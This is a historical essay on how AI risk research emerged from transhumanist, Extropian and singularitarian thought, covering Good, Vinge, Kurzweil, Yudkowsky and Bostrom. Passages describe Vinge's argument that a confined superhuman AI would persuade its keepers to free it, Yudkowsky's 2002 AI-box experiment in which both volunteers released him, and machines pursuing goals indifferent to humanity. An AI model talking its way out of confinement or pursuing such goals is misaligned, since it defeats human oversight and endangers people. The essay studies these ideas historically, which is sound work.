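# How AI risk scholarship separated from singularitarian and transhumanist thought

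## Transhumanism, the singularity and AI risk: what each claims

AI risk scholarship is research and argument about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, up to and including extinction. Many of the first people to argue that AI posed such a danger belonged to a small circle in the 1990s that hoped to use technology to move beyond the human condition, and some of them wanted to speed up the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Their successors have since dropped much of that circle's language and some of its hopes, though critics say they have dropped less than they claim. The dispute depends on what the older movements held, what the argument for AI risk asserts, and how far the two overlap.

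### The movements

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intellect and body. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, gave a representative statement of it in *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998). He began by rejecting the assumption, which he found in nearly all political thought, that human nature is constant. He then listed things that might change it. The list starts with superintelligent machines, meaning AI that outclasses the best human brains in practically every discipline, including social skills. It also includes drugs and gene therapies that reshape personality, vastly longer lives, space colonies, "uploading" (the transfer of a mind to a computer), and the extinction of intelligent life.

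The factual half of this view, the Technology Postulate, is the hypothesis that several of these changes, or others as profound, will become feasible within about seventy years and possibly much sooner. Bostrom called it falsifiable. The other half is the value judgement that those who want to become posthumans (beings whose capacities greatly exceed those of present humans) should have the chance. In a 2001 postscript, Bostrom wrote that his attention had moved towards obstacles and downsides, and that planning to minimise the risks was now a central concern.

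Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, formed around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s and 1990s. The movement used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) presents Extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism. It differs from transhumanism in general mostly in its temperament and politics. Under the principle of practical optimism, More urged people to dismiss gloom and act on positive expectations, and under the principle of open society, he rejected coercive central control by experts. He saw humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and wanted science to speed the passage to a posthuman condition. He wanted powerful technologies to be developed carefully but not stifled. In his principle on technology, he listed AI among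 fifteen developments that would speed the change, and he did not single it out as a danger.

Singularitarianism is the belief that a technological singularity is possible and desirable, combined with action to bring it about well. A technological singularity is a point at which technology, usually through smarter-than-human intelligence, changes human life beyond present recognition. Authors have defined the singularity differently and disagreed about who counts as a singularitarian. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled, in a remark reproduced on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that he asked Plus for ownership of the word and received it. He then defined it "to involve activism". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes the singularity as a secular event,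 possible and good for the world, that singularitarians work to bring about. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil broadened the word to cover anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life, whether or not they act on it.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on runaway change

The oldest argument behind these movements comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave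 human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who repeat the passage often drop the condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat complains. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat reads the condition and the opening sentence together in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good wanted the machine because he thought people could not solve the problems of the Cold War unaided, but he did not assume that they would know how to control it, so the machine would have to tell them.

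Good had put the danger more bluntly in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion would lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them the aim of serving human beings. By 1998 he was gloomier. In an autobiographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in his famous first sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

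The inference from "a better machine" to "an explosion" requires the further assumption that designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Otherwise, the sequence slows down and may stall. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

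Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its lasting name at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so close that user and machine count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. He considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity, since fast progress without it would only produce more riches. Once such intelligence existed, he argued, people's existing models of the world would no longer work, and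 they could no longer forecast what would follow.

Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he also described what would happen if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of his day could be as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever "wake up". This scenario illustrates the gap in Good's inference.

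Vinge was pessimistic about control, and this part of his essay comes closest to later writing on AI risk. He thought confining the machine would fail, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestrained rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. Competition would also defeat any ban, since a country that gave up an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He named human extinction as one possible outcome and doubted that it was the most frightening one. Beyond these warnings, he also sketched near-immortality and minds that merge and grow,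 and he ended by saying that the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

Kurzweil's version is the most precise about dates and the most hopeful. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, which means conversing by text so well that nobody can tell it from a human. He told the radio programme Science Friday that the prediction also covered artificial general intelligence, a computer that can do anything a human can. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept both that date and 2045, his date since 2005 for the singularity itself. He bases both dates on the thesis of accelerating change, that technology improves along exponential curves predictable enough to date future milestones. He explains the acceleration by a "law of accelerating returns", which says that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design.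 His main evidence is the price of computation. A dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote as it had in 2005, and he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. The two figures are consistent, since a factor of 11,200 is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, which would take about eighteen years.

Predicting when machines will gain an ability requires knowing how much computation the ability needs and when someone will write the software, as well as the price curve for computation. Vinge, who relied on a similar curve, expected writing the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts. This is one reason he gave a range of twenty-five years, while Kurzweil gives a single year.

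Vinge and Kurzweil also mean different things by "singularity". Kurzweil means a merger of people and AI, in which nanotechnology will connect the brain to computers in the cloud, human intelligence will grow by a factor of millions, and AI will extend people's abilities rather than compete with them. He dates this to sixteen years after machines reach the human level, whereas Good and Vinge expected runaway growth in machine intelligence to follow soon after that point. Vinge thought that nobody could see past the singularity, but Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own cognition quickly enough to adapt. Yudkowsky later sorted these differences into three "schools", but other writing blurs them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that later authors called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and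 cites both Vinge and Kurzweil. This describes Vinge's use of the term more accurately than Kurzweil's.

### The argument for AI risk

The basic argument for AI risk needs less than any of these three authors claimed. It has four steps:

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability, including in the activities that give people control over their world.
2. The goals of such machines may not be human goals.
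3. People may find such machines hard to correct or to switch off.
4. The result could be a catastrophe, up to human extinction.

The first three are premises. The fourth follows from them only with an explanation of how a machine with other goals would get the means to do great harm, and why pursuing its goals would lead it to do so. AI risk scholars have spent much of their effort on that explanation. Because of the word "may", the argument establishes only a possibility, and anyone who wants governments or laboratories to act on it has to say how probable the steps are.

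None of the steps was new when AI risk became a field. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early statements, among them a 1951 passage in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. Good's 1959 remark about giving machines the aim of serving human beings implies the second step, since machines sure to have that aim would not need to be given it. Good's condition of docility and Vinge's thought experiment about the locked house concern the third step, and both men also wrote about extinction.

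Yudkowsky turned the second step into a research problem he called Friendly AI, his early term for a superintelligence designed to be good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether the actions of a created mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring". "Uncaring" is the important word because the argument holds even if the machine hates no one, as long as human welfare plays no part in what it pursues.

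The four steps include no date, exponential curve or posthumans, and they do not require change to be fast. A slow transition would weaken the argument, though, because the third step is less likely to hold if people have decades rather than months to notice and repair a fault.

### Common ground and disputes

Transhumanists, singularity writers and AI risk scholars agree that machine superiority is possible. Vinge described a 1992 workshop whose participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, a belief found in all the work discussed above. All three groups also hold that change could be fast by historical standards, but their timescales range from the day or two after the precipitating event that Vinge contemplated to the seventy years in Bostrom's postulate.

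The singularity and AI risk arguments differ in how much they rely on forecasting. Kurzweil's case depends on dated curves, without which he could hope for the singularity but not say when it would come. An AI risk scholar can regard every such date as worthless and keep the whole argument. Deep uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive may even strengthen the case for early work, since it means no one can be sure there is plenty of time to prepare.

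Hardly anyone in this literature claims that the outcome will be good whatever people do. Max More rejected faith in any outside force that would deliver progress. Kurzweil writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenges of the transition, "our very survival is in question". A later singularitarian book, Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, warns that the transformation is likely to be "profoundly bad" if people do not pay attention. The disagreement is about what kind of effort a good outcome requires. More's optimism relies on general human energy and ingenuity. AI risk scholars hold that an energetic and ingenious society could still build a machine with the wrong goals, and that avoiding this is a separate technical problem that has to be solved deliberately.

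Kurzweil's answer to them is the merger. If the superintelligence is an extended human mind, its goals are human goals and the second step fails. This works only if the merger comes before, or together with, separate machines of equal power, and his own schedule puts human-level AI sixteen years before the merger. It also assumes that enhanced people would be safe for everybody else. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself suspected that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one shaped by an evolved animal's habits of deadly competition.

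The last dispute is about whether becoming posthuman is a goal. More plainly thought it was, while Bostrom in 1998 treated it as an option people should have. The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on the answer, because a person who longs to be uploaded and a person disgusted by the idea both have reason to fear extinction. But the answer does affect what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose humans gave way over some centuries, peacefully and by choice, to posthuman descendants. A transhumanist could call this humanity's success, while others would call it the end of humanity. The later concept of existential risk, which covers the permanent loss of humanity's future potential as well as extinction, doesn't settle whether a posthuman future is part of that potential.

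### Five respects in which a separation can occur

Whether AI risk scholarship has separated from this older thought may therefore depend on whether we compare their vocabulary, institutions, arguments, people and money, or values.

Vocabulary is the easiest evidence of separation to check, but also the weakest, because an author who stops writing "singularity" and "Friendly AI" may have changed only their terms and not their beliefs. The next kind of evidence is whether the organisations, conferences and publications that carry AI risk work are still those of the transhumanist movement, even if their names have changed.

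As an argument, the case for AI risk is separable if a person can accept it while rejecting everything that only transhumanists or singularitarians believe. Its four steps met that standard from the start. The remaining question is whether particular authors relied on those steps alone or also used forecasts with specific dates and hopes for a posthuman future as support.

Ties of people and money exist where the same individuals lead the work and the same donors pay for it. A critic may reasonably care about these ties because they can affect which questions researchers ask and which risks donors fund, but they do not make an argument false.

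Values are the hardest to observe. They concern what AI risk scholars want to protect when they speak of humanity's future, including whether they would count the loss of a world of enhanced or artificial successors as part of the harm of a catastrophe. Someone can give up the vocabulary, leave the institutions and argue only from the four steps, and still hope for such a world.

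## 1990s to 2004: AI risk is first argued inside the transhumanist movement

Good and Vinge each wrote a few paragraphs about the danger from superhuman machines. The first people to work on it for years and write about it at length belonged to the transhumanist movement and wanted superintelligent machines to exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most prolific of them, at first tried to get such a machine built as fast as possible and without safeguards, because he thought it would be good by nature.

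### The Extropians argue about Vinge

Transhumanists met largely by email. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thought its mailing list perhaps mattered more, because many people first came across transhumanism there in the mid-1990s. Regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden. Bostrom, who was part of this circle and so not a neutral judge, acknowledged that the posts varied greatly in quality but thought the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals.

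In fifteen selected posts from September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated what Vinge had claimed about the singularity and whether he had good reasons for it. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that computers had become much faster over the past century while growth hardly changed. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter, but that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and calculated a doubling time of about two years, but he doubted that this was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

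Hanson found the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth in an essay by Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen. Yudkowsky supposed that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers as capable as people then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, but they then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so on these assumptions computing power goes to infinity within four years.

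Like Good's argument, this one fails if improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. Hanson raised a similar objection. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 with no matching change in how fast hardware improved, and that nobody would expect twice as many engineers next year to halve hardware's doubling time.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration. His real argument was that once technology can improve intelligence, each improvement speeds up the next. He also believed in the singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself. He expected to have a mind with superhuman scientific ability within five years if he were given as much computing power as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a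 year later.

Vinge joined in but committed himself to less than Hanson had hoped. He claimed that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and that it would make progress harder to understand. He ranked a very abrupt takeoff as the first possibility. His second was that there would be no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhumans.

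In these posts, the Extropians hardly discussed whether the new minds would treat people well. Finney compared people to insects, which know almost nothing about humans but can still predict enough of their behaviour to survive among them. Mitchell Porter, who joked that he had settled every open question by flipping a coin, reported that a superintelligence would not uplift humanity and that its willingness to leave people alone remained uncertain. The Extropians may have discussed the danger at more length elsewhere, but here they treated superintelligence as a problem in forecasting and economics.

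### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky wanted a movement as well as a discussion. He started a mailing list for singularitarians in March 1999 and published *The Singularitarian Principles* on 1 January 2000. In the revised version of April 2001, he separated four principles that define a singularitarian from several more that describe what most singularitarians believe.

The principle of Activism requires a singularitarian to act to make the singularity more likely, not just believe in it. Yudkowsky treated this as a matter of degree, assigning 25 per cent to a person who helps when a chance comes along, 50 per cent to one who looks for chances, and 80 per cent to one who plans and creates them.

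He tried to keep mysticism out with the principle of Ultratechnology, which held that the singularity would be a natural event that people cause with machines. Someone who privately identified it with Armageddon could still join, but should keep quiet about it and not let it affect the engineering. By his test, anything done by pressing a button was technology and anything done by chanting a spell was magic. He wanted the rule enforced strictly because he expected "loonies" to turn up once the movement went public. So he was already worried about the singularity's resemblance to religious prophecy, which critics have pointed to ever since.

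The singularitarian principle of globalism means wanting the singularity for everyone, as a libertarian wants liberty for everyone. Someone who hopes to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind is not a singularitarian. But the principle only requires people to share humanity's fate, so someone could believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity and still be a singularitarian, provided they expected to die too.

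The descriptive principle of Apotheosis expresses the hope that every human being can grow endlessly in mind and life. Yudkowsky then lists ways this could prove impossible. In the scenario he thought was probably the most common, superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, and people end up "broken up into spare atoms". This is the second step of the argument for AI risk, and it appears in a manifesto for building superintelligence. He did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He wrote that perhaps the superintelligences would be right and people would agree with them if they understood the issues.

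Under the principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky went further and thought that even if everyone knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, humanity might still share the goal of creating one. Dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. AI risk scholars regard that extermination as the catastrophe to avoid. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky accepted much of their factual premise, but not yet the value judgement that makes it a reason for caution.

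He also wanted speed for the sake of survival. He argued that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. A superintelligence, unlike a superweapon, could have a conscience. He also argued that delay would let people already alive die of old age, and he hoped his four living grandparents would live to see the singularity.

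### The Singularity Institute

On the same New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, including weapons, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. His remedy was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using its improved intelligence each time. He wrote that AI had to arrive by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to come before nanotechnology, but he did not claim that it probably would.

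He planned to get there by releasing the core software as open source and building an industry on it. The first product would be AI tools that help programmers find errors, and the profits would draw in more developers. A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the central work. He expected most of its money to come eventually from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also expected opposition, and thought singularitarians should be ready to fight AI regulation, evade it if it passed, and move the project to Australia or China if they had to.

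Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 and within weeks declared much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a small private team could build the seed AI without the open-source project or the industry.

According to its own history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as it is now called, began "with the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, gives the purpose on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The difference may be explained by timing. A charity files its tax form after the year has ended, so the word "Friendly" may date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing *Creating Friendly AI*. On either account, the founders set up the institute to build a superintelligence,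 not to warn people about one.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his error in a series of blog posts, several of them from September 2008. He warned that he was no longer sure in what order or in which years things had happened, but his documents from 2000 and 2001 allow a partial check.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky traces his early belief that a superintelligence would be moral to his regard for intelligence. As a boy, he decided that adults who valued experience above intelligence did not understand intelligence. When he encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. When somebody objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he assumed they were undervaluing intelligence as those adults had. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to build his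 own moral code, and that nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so a superintelligence would surely be "supermoral". The inference is weak because, although understanding ethics may well require intelligence, a mind can understand what people value and not care about it.

By 1997 he also had an argument for building a superintelligence even if he was wrong about this. If life has meaning, a superintelligence will discover what is right and do it. If life has no meaning, nothing is right or wrong, so this case gives no reason against building one. So if anything is right, building a superintelligence is right. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identifies the flaw as his assumption that if something is right, there must be an argument for it that compels every possible mind. Without that assumption, there is a third case, in which some things are right but the superintelligence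 does not act on them.

Yudkowsky's first, small doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own reasoning he could ignore this, since in a meaningless world it would not be particularly right to respect anyone's preferences. But those people had a motive to oppose his project and support a safer one, and he could not stand the idea of a fight over the singularity. He also felt that Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute out of altruism and would presumably prefer to live, should not come to regret helping him. So he began to consider how a programmer could write a fallback morality into an AI, in case superintelligences did not work one out for themselves. He now thinks his motives mattered much less than the work, which made him think for the first time about morality as something a programmer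 specifies.

In 2001 Yudkowsky still saw Friendly AI as a precaution. He recalls that he was undecided whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips, but recommended a design known to be friendly over one that might not be, just to be sure. The revised Principles from April of that year support this account. He writes in them that he had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical", still calls this "probably true", and adds that the invention of Friendly AI has made things more complicated. *Creating Friendly AI* was published in full two months later.

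Yudkowsky had noticed that AI could be dangerous, but his strategy changed less than his theory, and he still wanted to start programming. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explains that admitting ignorance would have lowered his status and slowed down a singularity he considered right and necessary. Mostly, though, he didn't want to give up being able to say he was ready to start coding.

In 2002, Yudkowsky did test one possible safeguard, which was to confine the AI. Vinge had argued that a superhuman mind would talk its way out of any confinement, and Yudkowsky tested this by playing a confined AI in text conversations with two volunteers. Both let him out. This is weak evidence, since he chose not to publish the conversations and nobody else can judge what persuaded the volunteers. But it does count against the assumption that a human guard would obviously refuse to release an AI.

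The last step began with a criticism of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on general intelligence. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether its AI design stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind was probably too hard for human engineers to design. Then, for a science-fiction story he never finished, he invented a physical effect that forces a chosen outcome without thinking. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how this gave him a third case to compare with human intelligence and natural selection. All three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes, but only human intelligence is anything like a person. He called the general category an "optimization process".

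This undid his old belief because nothing in such a process checks whether its goals are wise or kind. The process uses a model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, scores those outcomes with a rule called a "utility function", and takes the actions that lead to high scores. A better model makes the machine better at reaching high-scoring outcomes but leaves the scoring rule unchanged. With a different rule, the same machinery would steer toward a completely different future. Philosophers and AI researchers now call this idea the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

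Yudkowsky then reexamined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. Insofar as the design made sense at all, the machine would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

*Could Anything Be Right?* describes another problem. Yudkowsky had not known how to find out what is right, and had expected a superintelligence to work out a procedure for doing so. But the superintelligence would need a criterion to recognise a good procedure, and an earlier criterion to recognise that one as good. If the programmer cannot put the first criterion into the original program, it is hard to see where any later version would get it.

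One reader of the 2008 post, signing as Roko, objected that not every mind maximises a utility function, that his own did not, and that committing to build a superintelligence that did was dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not good optimisers. Roko's objection matters for deciding what engineers should build and predicting what they will build. It does not make the belief Yudkowsky gave up true. That belief was about every superintelligence, so one possible machine with high intelligence and bad goals is enough to refute it.

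Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, date the whole change to roughly 2000 to 2003 and its final stage to 2003. One commenter remembered the main change happening about a year earlier and described his "intense relief" when a text on Friendly AI appeared. The dates may refer to different changes. By 2001 Yudkowsky thought designers ought to give an AI good goals, and by about 2003 he thought failing to do so would be lethal.

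He still wanted a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly one should aim for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He apologised for still calling it an AI, since he now considered "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" more accurate.

### Bostrom's route

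Nick Bostrom, who made his career in universities, reached a similar position without a dramatic conversion. He and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to bring together transhumanists of every political persuasion. They also wanted, as Bostrom later put it, a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. The first deliberate attempt to move away from the early movement's style therefore came from fully committed transhumanists.

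The association produced a declaration, a long FAQ on which more than fifty people commented, an annual conference called TransVision, and an online *Journal of Transhumanism*. It was a loose network until 2001, when Bostrom, then teaching at Yale, met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker. Hughes became secretary and turned it into a formal organisation with a constitution. By 2005, when Bostrom was at Oxford, the association had about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries, and volunteers did all its work.

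The journal later changed its name to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where Bostrom published "Existential Risks" in 2002. He listed AI among many such risks, alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and the misuse of nanotechnology. He warned that the makers of the first superintelligence might give it the wrong goal by mistake. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, for example, it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who had asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he offered this as a subjective opinion, without calculating it.

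Bostrom's "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003) focused on superintelligence. He argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives, and gave the example of a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips and which converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He therefore argued that designers should give a superintelligence a philanthropic top goal from the start. He thought this goal would last, because a machine that truly had it would have no reason to turn itself into one that did not.

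He thought the best way to minimise the overall danger was to build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he was thinking about nanotechnology. Let *n* be the chance of surviving advanced nanotechnology without superintelligence to help, and *s* the chance of surviving superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is *n* × *s*. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology, so on these assumptions the chance is close to *s*, which is higher than *n* × *s*.

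The argument's weak point is that *s* depends on how much people understand about giving machines good goals, and haste leaves them less time to learn. Bostrom acknowledges this with the phrase "with great care," but the argument alone doesn't determine how much care is worth how much delay.

In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Bostrom noted that transhumanists disagreed about whether a singularity was likely. He added that their programme would survive even if superintelligence, uploading and molecular nanotechnology all proved impossible, since drugs, genetic engineering and better medicine could also transform human life. The World Transhumanist Association and the Singularity Institute nevertheless remained close, and the institute was one of the sponsors of the association's TransVision conference in August 2004.

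### Bill Joy's warning and the transhumanist replies

The warning that reached the most people in these years came from outside the movement. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, more than a year before the full version of *Creating Friendly AI*. A conversation with Ray Kurzweil had alarmed him, and he took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously. He differed from the transhumanists mainly in how he felt about the future they described and what he wanted to do about it.

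Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. Their products might copy themselves, so the harm from one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but he expected that small groups would be able to use the new technologies with little more than knowledge. He also feared that his own work on software might help to build the machines that would replace humanity. His remedy, which he called "relinquishment", was to give up developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon its biological weapons.

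Max More replied in the essay "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", arguing that relinquishment could not work worldwide and would sacrifice the many people whom the same technologies could save from disease and ageing. Kurzweil accepted some limits, for example on nanomachines that can replicate freely in nature, but argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it.

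The fullest set of arguments from the AI side is in Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression. He didn't mention Joy, and the first version of the Principles was three months older than Joy's essay. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet, which makes it all the more striking that he opposed banning it. Yudkowsky had four reasons:

- If democracies ban a technology, rogue states or terrorists will develop it.
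- Every technology has supporters who fear some other technology, so a movement that starts banning things will tear itself apart.
- Fear spreads, and a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI.
- Nobody knows enough about the future to steer it by suppressing research, and the banned work might turn out to be necessary for AI.

The first and last reasons concern whether a ban would make people safer. The first is an empirical claim about enforcement, and Yudkowsky weakened it by supporting efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which also depend on governments watching and restraining one another. The middle two are mostly about protecting the movement and its favourite project. They could persuade someone who already wanted AI, but would give Joy no reason to change his mind.

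Bostrom took a position between the two sides. In "Existential Risks" he agreed that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance. But he argued that they can influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. He called this differential technological development. This let transhumanists take Joy's fears seriously without accepting his remedy, and Bostrom applied it when he argued for building superintelligence before nanotechnology.

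Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom reached the same conclusion about AI that Joy reached about his three technologies. They proposed building a superintelligence with the right goals, and their arguments about how fast to build it were mainly about what else might kill everyone first. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, has since moved a long way towards Joy's position. It now holds that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development altogether until somebody has worked out how to give a superintelligence human values.

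## 2005 to 2012: the risk argument is separated from Kurzweil's forecast

Bill Joy had taken his fears from Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, so readers who doubted the forecasts had an easy reason to dismiss the fears. Between 2005 and 2012, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others made the case for AI risk without relying on those forecasts. They argued that machines might improve themselves quickly even if technology does not advance as Kurzweil predicted, and that one cannot infer what a machine will try to do from how capable it is.

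### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce the functions of a human brain, or about 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation. Each year's new machines would therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains.

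Kurzweil did not call this the singularity, because it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. He expected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and one year's spending would buy 10³⁵, a billion times the human total. He considered that profound enough and set the date at 2045.

If the growth rate is right, even large errors in the other inputs may shift a date of this kind relatively little. Kurzweil's most cautious estimate for a single brain is 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his preferred figure. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so at one doubling a year, the rate he gave in 2005, the higher estimate delays the date by about ten years.

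The growth rate matters far more. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows little more than a dozen years for them, or about five months each. His date therefore depends on the growth rate continuing to rise. His 2024 book gives sixteen months per doubling, and at that rate the same increase would take forty years.

Kurzweil also called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", since fast computers do not think without the right software. He expected that software to come largely from studying the brain. Scanner resolution was doubling every year, and he predicted that in the 2020s billions of microscopic robots would travel through the brain's capillaries and record it from inside. Nobody has built such robots, and brain scans contributed little to the AI systems of the 2020s, so if human-level AI arrives on his schedule, it will have come by a different route.

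In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) argues that machines would go on to surpass people because information technology keeps accelerating and machines can share what they know instantly. This answer does not use Good's reason, that a better designer can design a still better one. The trends Kurzweil charts began long before any machine could do research, and he expects them to take machines up to the human level and past it in much the same way.

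### Kurzweil on the dangers

Kurzweil wrote a lot about catastrophe, despite his reputation as an optimist. In the 1980s he left engineered viruses out of a book because he didn't want to give anyone ideas, and then faced criticism for ignoring the pitfalls of technology. By 2005 he was giving a whole chapter to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics he mostly meant "strong" AI, at or above the human level. He wrote that in public debates with Joy, he often spent most of his time defending Joy's view that the dangers were feasible.

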